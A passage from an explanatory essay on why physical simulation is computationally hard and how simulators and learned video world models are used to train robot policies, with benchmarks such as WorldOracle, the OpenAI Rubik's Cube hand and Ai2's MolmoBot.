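Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the water's velocity at each point, $p$ its pressure, $\rho$ its density and $\nu$ its viscosity, or resistance to flowing. A chess program can apply the rules once and get the exact next position, but nobody has a formula that does this for a stirred bowl of water. A program has to divide the water into small cells and time into short steps, estimate the change in each cell, and repeat. The amount of computation depends on the number of cells and steps.

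### How the cost grows

In turbulent water, large eddies break up into smaller ones, until the smallest are so small that viscosity smooths them away. A simulation that leaves nothing out needs cells about as small as these last eddies. Their size depends on the *Reynolds number*,

$$Re = \frac{UL}{\nu},$$

where $U$ is the typical speed of the swirling and $L$ is the size of the largest eddies. For a bowl with eddies 10 centimetres across that move at 10 centimetres a second, $Re$ is about 10,000.

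The usual estimate of the cost appears in *Anomalous Scaling of Structure Functions and Dynamic Constraints on Turbulence Simulations*. The smallest eddies measure about $L\,Re^{-3/4}$, which is 0.1 millimetres in the bowl. That makes $Re^{3/4}$, or 1,000, cells along each edge and a billion in all. Smaller cells also require shorter time steps, because the water should not cross several cells in one step, so the number of steps grows as $Re^{3/4}$ too. The total work is

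$$\big(Re^{3/4}\big)^3 \times Re^{3/4} = Re^3,$$

or about a trillion cell updates for the time the water takes to cross the bowl once. Ten times the Reynolds number costs a thousand times more. *Influence of the spatial resolution on fine-scale features in DNS of turbulence* (2014) cites a steeper estimate, $Re^4$, for simulations that also have to get the finer statistics of the flow right.

Some complete simulations are feasible despite the computation they require. *Computers and turbulence* (2019) describes them as "essentially equivalent to experiments", and the first one of flow between two walls, which used 4 million grid points in 1987, has long been trivial to repeat. Its Reynolds number, by the measure used for flow near walls, was close to that of the air around a flying bird. The number for air along an airliner's fuselage is 200 times higher than the bird's. Since the computation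 required grows as the 15/4 power of this number, simulating the airliner's flow takes roughly 400 million times as much. A simulation under way in 2019 reached a quarter of the airliner's number, so the airliner's flow would take about 180 times as much computation as that simulation. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, closing that gap would take 15 years.

Chemistry takes even more computation. To work out from first principles how strongly a glue sticks or whether a catalyst works, a program has to calculate how electrons hold atoms together. Chemists usually treat a method called CCSD(T) as the standard of accuracy, but the work it requires grows as the seventh power of the size of the molecule. Doubling the size takes $2^7 = 128$ times as much work. If a water molecule took one second, a molecule a hundred times as large would take $100^7$ seconds, or about three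 million years. Chemists make the work grow far more slowly by ignoring the weak influence of distant electrons on one another.

Another kind of simulation takes less computation because it treats each atom as a ball, with the forces between balls worked out in advance, but it still needs a very large number of steps. The lightest atoms in a molecule vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a typical program advances by 2 femtoseconds at a time. Many proteins take a millisecond or longer to fold or change shape, and simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. A computer that ran 1,000 steps a second would need 16 years, and one that ran 100,000 would need about two months. A thousand computers could simulate a thousand molecules at once, but they couldn't split the millisecond between them, because every step starts from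 the result of the one before.

A robot simulator usually avoids this much computation. The program for pushing a box replaced roughly $10^{26}$ atoms with a position, a speed and a coefficient of friction, and it failed because the coefficient was wrong, not because the atoms were missing. So the calculations above refute King only if he meant that a program could start from the basic laws and derive everything else. A simulator for training has to start from a much higher-level description, which somebody has to choose.

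### Why more precision buys little extra time

Some systems magnify small errors so quickly that even a simulator with perfect rules is of limited use. One example is a row of pool balls, each 5.7 centimetres across, with gaps of 57 centimetres between them. A player shoots a ball at the first, which hits the second, and so on. If a ball's direction is slightly off, it strikes the next ball off-centre and sends it away at an angle ten times as large, because the gap is ten times the width of a ball. If the player's aim is accurate to a millionth of a radian, the fifth collision sends a ball off at an angle of almost 6 degrees, and it misses its neighbour. With an aim a thousand times more accurate, this happens after eight collisions.

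This rapid growth of small differences is called *chaos*. If an error that starts at $\delta$ grows as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, a forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable size $\Delta$, which happens at

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Because the initial error $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm, each halving of $\delta$ extends the forecast by the same amount of time, $\ln 2/\lambda$. Suppose that a fluid simulation can halve its error by halving the width of its cells in all three directions and the length of its time steps. Each extension then multiplies the amount of computation by 16, so three extensions multiply it by 4,096.

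Lee wrote that simulation gets "exponentially more difficult" as tasks become more complex. Taken literally, this is true of the precision needed to forecast a chaotic system further ahead, but not of fully resolved turbulence, where the computation required grows as a power of the Reynolds number.

Rolling dice are a familiar example of chaos. Davis and Marcus note in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* that a program can easily animate a plausible roll, but that predicting a real one is extremely hard even from precisely specified starting conditions. Such a prediction is rarely necessary in practice, though. A policy that learns to play backgammon needs simulated dice with the right odds, but the simulated rolls don't have to match particular real ones. A robot can also look at a rolling ball again after each bounce and correct its plan, so errors have less time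 to grow. Chaos is a serious obstacle mainly when a policy has to commit to a long sequence of actions in advance, or when engineers want to know how one specific attempt will end.

### Contact, friction and cloth

Everyday objects pose a different difficulty because the forces on them change abruptly. Walking, hammering and grasping all involve making and breaking contact. A table exerts no force on a falling cup until they touch, and then exerts a large one. A program that advances in fixed time steps can miss the moment of contact. In an example from Davis and Marcus, a compact disc dropped onto another from a height of 1 metre arrives at about 4.5 metres a second. They calculate that a time step longer than a third of a millisecond can put it above the other disc at one instant and below it at the next.

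Friction is abrupt too. In the textbook law, friction prevents two surfaces from sliding until the force needed to hold them still exceeds $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $N$ is the force pressing them together. A slight change in a gripper's squeeze can therefore determine whether it holds or drops an object.

The rules for rigid objects do not always determine the normal force $N$. If a four-legged table stands on a hard floor, adding 10 newtons to the load on each of two diagonally opposite legs and removing 10 newtons from each of the other two leaves the table balanced, so the rules allow both sets of loads. On a real floor, the loads depend on bending too slight to see, and they can affect how the table turns when a robot pushes one corner. A simulator has to use one set of loads, and different physics engines (the programs that calculate how objects move and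 collide) can produce different ones.

Cloth adds many more possible contacts. If a program represents a shirt by 10,000 points, almost 50 million pairs of points might touch. Good programs quickly discard the pairs that are far apart, but when the shirt is crumpled, many pairs are close together. A fluid has no fixed shape, and a simulated splash may need new surfaces whenever a drop breaks away.

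Even a simple object can go wrong because of the method of calculation. Davis and Marcus mention a pendulum that swings higher and higher in a simulation until it goes right over the top. This comes from using the position and speed at the start of each step to compute both at its end. For small swings, a step of length $\Delta t$ then multiplies the energy of a pendulum of length $\ell$ by

$$1 + \frac{g}{\ell}(\Delta t)^2.$$

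If a program simulates small swings of a frictionless 1-metre pendulum in steps of a hundredth of a second, and calculates each new position and speed from the old values, the pendulum's energy doubles about every seven seconds. An engineer who knows about this problem can prevent it without extra computation by updating the speed first and using the new speed to update the position.

Davis and Marcus cite a 2007 test by Adrian Boeing and Thomas Bräunl in which all seven physics engines tested gave obviously wrong answers to some simple problems. Each predicted, for instance, that three spheres dropped exactly on top of one another would form a stack. In a later test by Boeing and Bräunl, three accepted methods of fluid simulation gave radically different paths for a robot submarine trying to follow a wall. Engines have had many years to improve since then, so these tests provide little evidence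 about the best current ones. The disagreement over the submarine is harder to dismiss, because all three methods were accepted and each looked convincing alone.

### What a simulator can leave out

Leaving out detail can greatly reduce the computation a simulation needs. Turbulence researchers often compute only the large eddies and use a formula for the average effect of the small ones. They can also use a formula for the thin layer of fluid next to a surface. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) estimates the computation needed to simulate air flowing along a flat plate. When the Reynolds number increases tenfold, a complete simulation needs about 810 times as much computation, while one that uses both formulas needs about 14 times as much.

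The formulas work because people have studied such flows for decades and know what the small eddies do on average. Choosing a simplification generally requires some knowledge of the answer. As Davis and Marcus explain, a physics student treats a weight on a string as a point moving along a circle, which is quick and often more accurate than using a general-purpose engine. But the student has to know already that the string won't go slack, tangle or snap, since the circle would then be the wrong model. Davis and Marcus know of no algorithm that reliably finds an efficient simplification for any problem.

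Lee makes a similar point about designing rockets by simulation. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers must decide what to ignore, which requires knowing how rockets fail. For example, fuel can slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course. An engineer who knows this can add sloshing to the simulator, but can also just design a better tank. This argument understates the simulator's usefulness, since an engineer who knows that fuel sloshes still has to work out how large the baffles in the tank should be. Simulated practice can answer that kind of question, but it is much less help with a cause of failure that nobody thought to include.

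More realistic models need more information, so using the most realistic one available doesn't solve the problem. A physics engine calculates the next state from a complete description of the present one, while a robot may see only the front of a suitcase and not know what is inside. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) discusses the usual remedy of running the simulation many times with different guesses about the missing facts. Domain randomisation does the same during training. This works if someone can specify which values are plausible, but ten unknown properties with five plausible values each make almost 10 million combinations, and random sampling will cover most of them thinly.

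People can often predict physical outcomes without simulating them in detail. If you shut several objects in a box and shake it, you know that they are still inside, even though simulating their collisions would take a lot of computation. Davis and Marcus conclude that physical reasoning needs rules like "objects stay in a closed box" alongside simulation. A policy may not need an accurate simulation of every collision during training, but a simulator that gets the collisions wrong could let an object pass through the lid, and the policy would then learn something false.

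Building a simulator requires measuring the physical world, but the benefit can be large. Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, or a thousand simulated miles for every real one.

### Simulators learned from video

The best answer to these difficulties is to use a world model learned from video instead of writing the rules by hand. Nobody has to choose a model of friction or decide which eddies matter. Jim Fan, who directs AI research at the chip company NVIDIA, calls this "Simulation 2.0" in The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. NVIDIA sells the chips that run such models, but the argument deserves to be taken seriously because a video of somebody folding a towel shows the effects of friction and stiffness even if nobody has measured either.

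*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that takes a picture of a scene and a robot's motor commands and generates the next frames of video. Training started from a general video generator. Because recordings of robots are scarce, most of the training used 44,711 hours of first-person video of people, or about five years of continuous footage. The video shows people doing tasks such as pouring milk or packing boxes, but it doesn't record the commands that moved their hands.

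To fill this gap, a smaller network takes two successive frames and summarises the difference in 32 numbers. Another part of the network then has to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Since 32 numbers are far too few to store a picture, training leads the network to use them to record whatever moved, which in first-person video is mostly the person's hands. The main model then uses these numbers in place of motor commands and learns what tends to follow from them.

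In a second stage, Gao and colleagues replaced the layer that reads actions and retrained the whole model on recordings of a particular robot, this time using the robot's real commands. A third stage made the model faster. Like other video generators of its kind, the original gradually turns random noise into a picture, in 35 rounds. A copy learned to get nearly the same result in four, which raised the speed from 2.7 to 10.8 frames a second on one NVIDIA H100 chip but made the pictures somewhat less accurate.

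Training on the videos of people improved DreamDojo. Twelve volunteers compared clips of unfamiliar scenes, and 73.5% of the time they judged the larger version of DreamDojo more physically correct than the same kind of model trained without the human video. Gao and colleagues also tested actions that are rare in robot recordings, such as reaching for an object and missing it, where the improvement was small, with average squared error per pixel about 13% lower.

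Running a world model still takes far more computation than simulating chess. The first stage of training ran on 256 H100 chips, and adapting the model to a robot normally took 128. At 10.8 frames a second, one chip simulates one robot at about real-time speed, so a thousand years of practice would occupy a thousand chips for a year. Simulation avoids wear on the gripper and the need for someone to reset the objects, but it is much slower than AlphaZero's training, which generated more than a thousand games of chess a second.

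In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues report that their model's video stays stable for ten minutes at 15 frames a second. *WorldContact* (2026) predicts how soft objects deform, using time steps 20 times as long as those of the conventional simulator it learned from. It therefore needs less computation, but it presumably also learned that simulator's mistakes. Many video models predict only what a camera would see. According to *HapticWorld* (2026), none of the earlier models it reviews predicts force or torque, and a camera often can't show whether a grip is firm or about to slip.

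*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) presents 3D World Simulator, a model that predicts the signals from touch sensors in a robot's fingertips. It represents a scene as points in space instead of flat pictures and runs at 50 steps a second. The simulated space measures 52 by 32 by 28 centimetres, roughly the size of a microwave oven.

### A test against real robots

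A video can look right and still show the wrong outcome. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this by giving each world model the first picture and the motor commands from a recording of a real robot. A good simulator should produce a video that matches the recording. The test has 335 recordings of four tasks (picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers), performed by two kinds of robot and by human hands. In the recordings made under human control, which last about two minutes, roughly 40% of the attempts fail. These failures matter because a model that has seen mostly successful demonstrations may treat success as the normal result of closing a gripper.

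A video model used as a simulator appears to sometimes show a robot succeeding when the real robot fails. In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and picks up nothing, while the model's video shows it holding the fruit. A policy trained in that model would be rewarded for grasps that miss the fruit in reality.

The models were much better at predicting the robot than the things it touched. On AgiBot's G2 robot, the IRASim model scored 78.8 out of 100 for arm position and 29.1 for object position. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model had the same weakness on every robot. This is unsurprising, because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's motion depends on contact, friction and weight. But the task is about the object, and in one video the arm follows the real one closely yet leaves open a drawer that the real robot had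 closed.

Scores also fell as the videos got longer. The overall score in the table averages three measures: whether the physical outcome is right, whether the arm and objects are in the right places, and whether they look right.

| World model, on the G2 robot | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole recording | Physical outcome, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
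| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 38.3 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 33.4 |

Each model generates new frames from the ones it has already generated, so early mistakes carry over into all later frames. DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 lost about half their overall score this way. About 40% of the real attempts fail, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right about 60% of the time, which is about as good as the best model in the table's last column. This comparison is rough because the benchmark checks details such as which cup is in the gripper, not just whether the attempt succeeds.

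GE-Sim 2.0's lead may be partly due to the choice of robot. Its makers had trained it on AgiBot's previous robot, the G1, which resembles the G2, and AgiBot employees helped create the benchmark. On the other robot, the two-armed YAM, its lead over the next best model in the first 30 seconds was 6.8 points, compared with 19.9 on the G2. Several of the benchmark's creators also worked on DreamDojo, which did poorly, so there is little sign that they favoured their own model. A language model with vision judged the physical outcomes. When 119 people compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the benchmark's measures in about nine cases out of ten.

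World models may still be useful for practice despite these results. The training recordings for the G2 totaled only about 30 hours, and an object in slightly the wrong place may not matter to a policy that uses observations to correct its actions. But the results show that an attractive video is poor evidence of fidelity, and that the errors are concentrated at the point of contact, where conventional physics engines also have trouble.

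### Policies trained in world models

The more direct test is to train a policy in a world model and then run it on a real robot. 3D World Simulator did this for inserting a plug into a socket, folding a cloth and pushing a T-shaped block. For each task, it trained four kinds of policy to imitate 100 demonstrations collected on the real robot and, separately, 100 collected in the simulator. It reports that policies trained only on simulated demonstrations were about as successful on the real robot as those trained on real ones. Success was slightly lower for the block, which the paper attributes to an awkward camera angle.

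This result is impressive if it holds up, since plugs and cloth both involve difficult contact. It is compatible with the poor scores on WorldOracle for two reasons. First, the policies learned by imitating demonstrations of the task, so they did not search for the simulator's mistakes as a policy trained by trial and error would. Second, 3D World Simulator had itself learned from about 200 real recordings of each task, about two hours' worth. Training on the 100 real demonstrations would have needed fewer real recordings than building the simulator did. The simulator reduces the number of real recordings needed only when it produces many more demonstrations than went into it, or can be reused for something new.

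Policies trained with data from another world model, *BWM* (2026), reportedly succeeded in 71% of attempts on real robots, compared with 53% for the best competing world model. The difference shows that the quality of the simulator matters, but not how simulated practice compares with the same amount of real practice.

*Physical Canvas* (2026) comes closest to AlphaZero's method. Its world model predicts both vision and touch, and a policy practised in it by trial and error, using the group-comparison method that laboratories also use to train office agents. The policy's average success rate on four real tasks rose from 59.1% to 70.8%. It had already learned from demonstrations, so the practice improved an existing skill. The team had also trained the world model to agree with the outcomes of real attempts, which raised the correlation between a policy's success in the model and its success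 in reality from 0.60 to 0.89. This training is an obvious remedy for imagined grasps, but it requires more real attempts.

Robots can also use world models to predict the results of several possible actions before choosing one. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) looked for evidence that this beats a policy that maps camera images and instructions directly to actions. Of 160 benchmarks, only 11 explicitly compared the two approaches, and the survey concluded that "we cannot yet tell".

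The amount of real data each new task will need depends on whether a world model can handle objects it has never seen. A version of 3D World Simulator trained on more than 200 hours of recordings of 198 household objects is somewhat encouraging. Its error in predicting shape and position rose only from 9.6 to 12.1 millimetres on new objects. A planner could also use it to move four unfamiliar objects, including a rope and a piece of foam, with a robot arm that was not in the recordings. But an error of 12 millimetres matters much more when putting a plug in a socket than when moving a piece of foam.

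## Which physical skills carry over from simulation to reality

Humanoid robots can learn to walk in simulators, and the skill carries over to physical robots. According to Understanding AI, nearly every company that makes humanoids now trains walking this way. In March 2025, Figure described how its engineers built a copy of the Figure 02 robot in a physics engine and let it try to walk millions of times, with an automatic reward. The resulting policy also worked on the physical robot. Figure says the process produced "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours". The same method works less well for tasks that involve handling objects, such as hammering a nail.

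### A floor and a hammer

A floor is easy to simulate because it doesn't move, and the program needs only its shape and a few properties, such as friction and softness, to calculate how it affects a foot. The robot's body is more complicated, but the engineers who built it know the length, mass and motor strength of every part. The robot can also correct errors quickly. If its left foot slides a centimetre further than it would have in the simulator, it can put its right foot somewhere else half a second later.

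A hammer moves inside the hand that holds it. How it moves depends on friction at several small patches of contact, which the robot's cameras usually can't see because the fingers cover them. Then the hammer hits something. Suppose a 500-gram head travelling at 3 metres a second stops in two thousandths of a second. The average force is

$$F = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t} = \frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.002} = 750 \text{ newtons},$$

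or about 150 times the weight of the head. If the blow lands off-centre, part of this force twists the handle, and the grip either holds or slips. The next blow starts from wherever the hammer ended up, so errors accumulate, as the simulation lemma leads one to expect. A dropped hammer may also end the attempt.

The newsletter Construction Physics similarly explains that engineers understand how a body moves through space well enough to simulate it, but find it much harder to model the handling of objects, especially soft ones. Walking can also be hard to simulate, though, when the ground shifts under the robot's feet, as loose gravel does. And some handling tasks, such as setting a wooden block on a table, leave little room for large simulation errors.

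### When practice never succeeds

A policy can fail to learn hammering even in a perfect simulator. Suppose a hand moving at random reaches the hammer in one of every thousand attempts, grips it firmly in a thousandth of those, and hits the nail hard enough in a thousandth of those. Only one attempt in a billion succeeds, so at two seconds per attempt, the first reward arrives after about 63 years of practice. More accurate physics would not shorten that time. The policy fails at *exploration*, the part of trial and error in which the system finds behavior worth repeating.

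Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, measured how much this matters. They trained a simulated hand with 24 joints on four tasks, using three methods. The first gave a *sparse* reward, only for completing the task. The second gave a *shaped* reward, which also counted progress, such as getting the hammer closer to the nail. In the third, the policy imitated 25 successful demonstrations and then practised with the sparse reward, while training continued to pull it towards the demonstrations. The table gives the hours of simulated robot time each method needed to reach 90% success.

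| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Demonstrations and sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | never | 50 | 6.1 |
| Open a door | never | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Move a ball to a target | never | 98 | 5.8 |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 322 | 96 | 3.3 |

All three methods used the same simulator, so its fidelity can't explain why one learned to hammer in six hours and another never did. The demonstrations didn't add any real-world physics. People recorded the hammering demonstrations inside the simulator, using a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset, and an already trained program supplied those for the pen task. The pen task was the only one that random movement sometimes solved, and the only one the policy could learn from a sparse reward alone.

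After 50 hours with the shaped reward, the hand could drive the nail but held the hammer awkwardly. Understanding AI partly attributes this to the simulator's imperfect friction. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the reward, because a person's sense of good technique is hard to turn into a formula. Their explanation fits the results better, since demonstrations improved the technique while the friction stayed the same.

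The team never ran these policies on a physical hand, so we don't know whether either grip would work on a real hammer. The simulated nail was also very easy to drive. Its friction could resist at most 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kilograms, so you could have pushed it in with your thumb. Although the study is good evidence about exploration, it provides almost none about how closely the simulation matches reality. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) still uses a hammering task with the same 15-newton nail as a simulated test.

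Exploration is less of a problem in walking. A robot that falls after one metre has done better than one that falls at once, so a reward for distance lets even a robot that cannot yet walk learn from its attempts.

### Practising in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation addresses fidelity instead. Let $\lambda$ be the list of properties that the engineers vary, such as friction and mass, and let $P$ be the distribution from which the program draws them for each rollout. If $J_\lambda(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with properties $\lambda$, training looks for

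$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P}\big[J_\lambda(\pi)\big],$$

the policy with the best average over all these simulators.

A policy with the best average success rate across simulators can still fail in most of them. Suppose the box that has to slide half a metre has a friction coefficient that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. If the policy can shove only once and has no information about the friction, the most successful shove starts the box at about 1.9 metres a second. The box then stops within 5 centimetres of the mark if the coefficient is between 0.33 and 0.40, which covers 36% of the simulators. This shove gives the best average even though the box slides too far on every table with less friction, including the real one, whose coefficient is 0.25.

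A policy with a memory can do much better, because it can nudge the box first. A nudge at half a metre a second sends the box 4.2 centimetres if the coefficient is 0.30 and 5.1 centimetres if it is 0.25. From that distance the policy can infer the friction and choose the right shove for the rest of the way. Its action then depends on everything it has seen and done in the attempt,

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t),$$

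and not only on the latest observation $o_t$. Nobody has to program the nudge. If friction changes from one rollout to the next, a nudge raises the average reward, so training favours it. In a single simulator with fixed friction it would just waste time.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) combined wide randomisation with a policy that had a memory. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, then used it to control a real five-fingered robot hand holding a real cube. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, so the policy only had to carry them out.

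A program, rather than the team, chose the range of each property. Training began in one simulator, set to values measured on the real robot. Every so often, the program fixed one property at the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Gravity would not change in the laboratory, but varying it helped make the simulators so different that the policy couldn't memorise a solution for each and would have to learn to adapt.

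Akkaya and colleagues first compared methods on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 requested positions in a row.

| Policy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

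The simulated scores are fairly close, but the real ones differ by a factor of 12. The policy trained for 14 days with automatic ranges scored lower in simulation than the one trained with hand-chosen ranges but higher on the real hand, so choosing by simulated score would have meant choosing the worse policy. Each real score is an average of only ten trials. The team also reran a policy that had achieved 18.8 successes on the real hand in earlier work. This time it achieved 4.0, presumably because the hardware had changed, so a policy that transfers successfully may perform worse after the robot is repaired.

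With the cube itself, the best policy completed the full solution in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six, the source of the usual 20% and 60% figures. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the system had to estimate this from camera images, the hand got halfway twice and never finished. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. The full solution took 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, so a hand that completed each of these 43 steps 96% of the time would finish only about one attempt in six.

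There is good evidence that the policy adapted. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, flips became slower and then sped up again. A small network given only the policy's memory predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was at chance at the start of an attempt and rose above 80% within seconds. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) also reports that failures were most likely during the first few moves, while the policy was still adjusting.

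Randomisation mattered just as much for vision. A network trained without it estimated the cube's orientation with an error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Adding randomisation changed these errors to 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice, run over several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Later researchers have tried other ways to choose the ranges. *DexSim2Real* (2026), for example, compares OpenAI's automatic method with one in which a language model helps set them.

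Turning objects in a robot hand is still difficult. *FINGR* (2026) returns to the real Rubik's Cube seven years later. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), a different robot hand had to keep turning a plain cube, and each run ended when it dropped the cube. The researchers had measured the hardware and randomised the simulator, but still found a "significant performance gap" between simulation and reality. Their best policy averaged a score of 2.0 over ten real runs, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 32 because the hands and the scoring are too different.

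### The Allen Institute's simulated houses

Progress since 2019 is clearer in robot arms that pick up many different objects in rooms they were not trained in. For *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot work in 94,200 environments, mostly picking up and placing objects. They varied the lighting, surface textures, friction, masses and camera positions. At cloud prices, generating the data cost $2 to $5 per simulated hour, or $11,000 to $29,000 in total.

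The policy, MolmoBot, learned by imitation rather than by trial and error. A scripted program that knew the exact position of every object performed each task, and the researchers kept its 1.7 million successful attempts, which MolmoBot learned to imitate from camera images. This avoids the exploration problem, but it only works for tasks that can be scripted. MolmoBot also started from a model already trained on large numbers of images and texts, so "trained only in simulation" applies only to its robot data.

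MolmoBot succeeded in 95 of 120 attempts (79.2%) at tasks like putting an apple in a bowl, using a real robot arm in four rooms at two institutions. The best competing model, π0.5 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 47 (39.2%), although it had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. A version of MolmoBot with the same network design as π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 9.2% for π0. This second comparison is cleaner because network design can't explain the difference.

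Much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 probably comes from coping better with unfamiliar camera positions. Physical Intelligence's models, including π0.5, were trained mostly on images taken from over the robot's shoulder. In the kitchen, where the researchers put the camera in roughly that position, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts and MolmoBot in 21. In the other three rooms, π0.5 succeeded in only 31% of attempts and MolmoBot in 82%. Coping with unfamiliar viewpoints is useful for a robot in somebody's home, and simulation can teach it easily, but this result doesn't show that robots learn to grasp better from simulated physics than from real physics.

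Opening doors was harder. A policy trained only for this task succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. In nine attempts on real doors, it gripped the handle in four and opened the door in two. The robot's hardware developed faults in five of the nine, so the test is weak evidence about the policy.

Ai2's team limited the study to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because current simulators model those accurately enough. In a passage quoted in Understanding AI, the researchers exclude cloth, rope, food, liquids and grains, as well as tasks that depend on close contact, such as putting a peg in a hole. Hammering probably belongs on the list too.

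Other results vary widely, even with ordinary objects. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five policies trained only on its simulated data, with ten real attempts at each of four tasks. The best policy put a banana on a plate in 40% of attempts, poured from a scoop into a bowl in 30%, put a cup on a shelf in 20%, and hung a mug on a rack in 10%. The tasks ranked similarly by success rate in simulation, which suggests that some were hard to learn regardless of the simulator's fidelity.

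Simulation did better in *Zero-HLM* (2026), where a humanoid had to walk to a table and handle an object. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the object, a policy trained on simulated data succeeded in 69% of real attempts, compared with 23% for a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations. The policy trained on simulated data had up to eight times as many examples, covering more arrangements, so the comparison isn't equal in that sense, but simulators are meant to make such examples easy to produce.

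### Whether variety can replace accuracy

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Ai2 project, told Understanding AI that his team had bet on overcoming the sim-to-real gap with "large amounts of diversity in simulation". *MolmoB0T* partly tests this bet. Increasing the number of environments while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 barely changed performance. Adding more kinds of object improved scores in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. More demonstrations did help. These results suggest that variety in shapes and grasps matters more than variety in rooms. However, the test covered only picking things up, with 30 real attempts per condition, and each environment already contained several rooms, so Krishna could still be right about other kinds of variety.

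Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, goes further. He argues that a model that has learned to adapt to enough simulated environments and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world. His most striking evidence is a four-legged robot that kept walking after engineers had sawn its legs in half. Its policy had practised for the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator. The robot showed the same kind of adaptation as the Rubik's Cube hand, on a larger scale, but the skill was walking. In August 2026, Skild released a model called S1 that learned new tasks from people impressively quickly. This is evidence that the model is adaptable, but it doesn't necessarily show what simulation contributed.

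Most of the experts Understanding AI spoke to were less optimistic. Sergey Levine, who co-wrote the 2017 hammering study and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, has worked on the main alternative, learning directly from the real world. In the 2017 paper, Levine and his co-authors wrote that it is "very difficult" to specify or learn models of real systems "with significant contact dynamics". They used demonstrations to reduce the amount of practice needed. If demonstrations can cut it from 50 hours to six, a robot might do all its practice on real hardware, where the physics doesn't have to be simulated. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported that a real robot hand had learned to open a door after 16 hours of trial and error.

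Real practice also has drawbacks. Construction Physics reports that Physical Intelligence has put robots to work in a chocolate factory near its offices to collect data on the job. But very few robots do useful work yet, and a robot that repeats one job in one place produces repetitive data. Pathak calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need data to become useful and have to be useful to collect much of it.

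The two camps disagree less than it seems about what has been shown, because Krishna's results concern rigid objects and Levine's doubts concern tasks where contact forces decide the outcome. They still dispute whether enough variety in simulation can make up for a wrong model of contact. Randomisation covers only what the engineers thought to vary, so a policy cannot practise squeezing a sponge if all 94,200 environments treat every object as rigid.

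### Correcting a simulator from real failures

Engineers don't have to choose between simulated and real practice, because they can use each real failure to correct the simulator before they train again, in the loop that Ben Recht described. For numbers such as friction, the correction is a matter of fitting. If $x_t$ is what the real machine did at time $t$, and $\hat x_t(\lambda)$ is what the simulator predicts for the same commands, the engineers choose

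$$\hat\lambda = \arg\min_\lambda \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat x_t(\lambda)\rVert^2.$$

Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to OpenAI's real robot hand and to its simulated version, and found that the joints moved visibly differently. Part of the problem was the structure of the simulated fingers, not just their parameter values. The last two joints of a simulated finger always bent by about the same amount, while in the real hand, as in a human one, one joint bends before the other. The team had to add a simulated tendon and pulleys before it could fit the simulator's parameters, and the policies then did significantly better.

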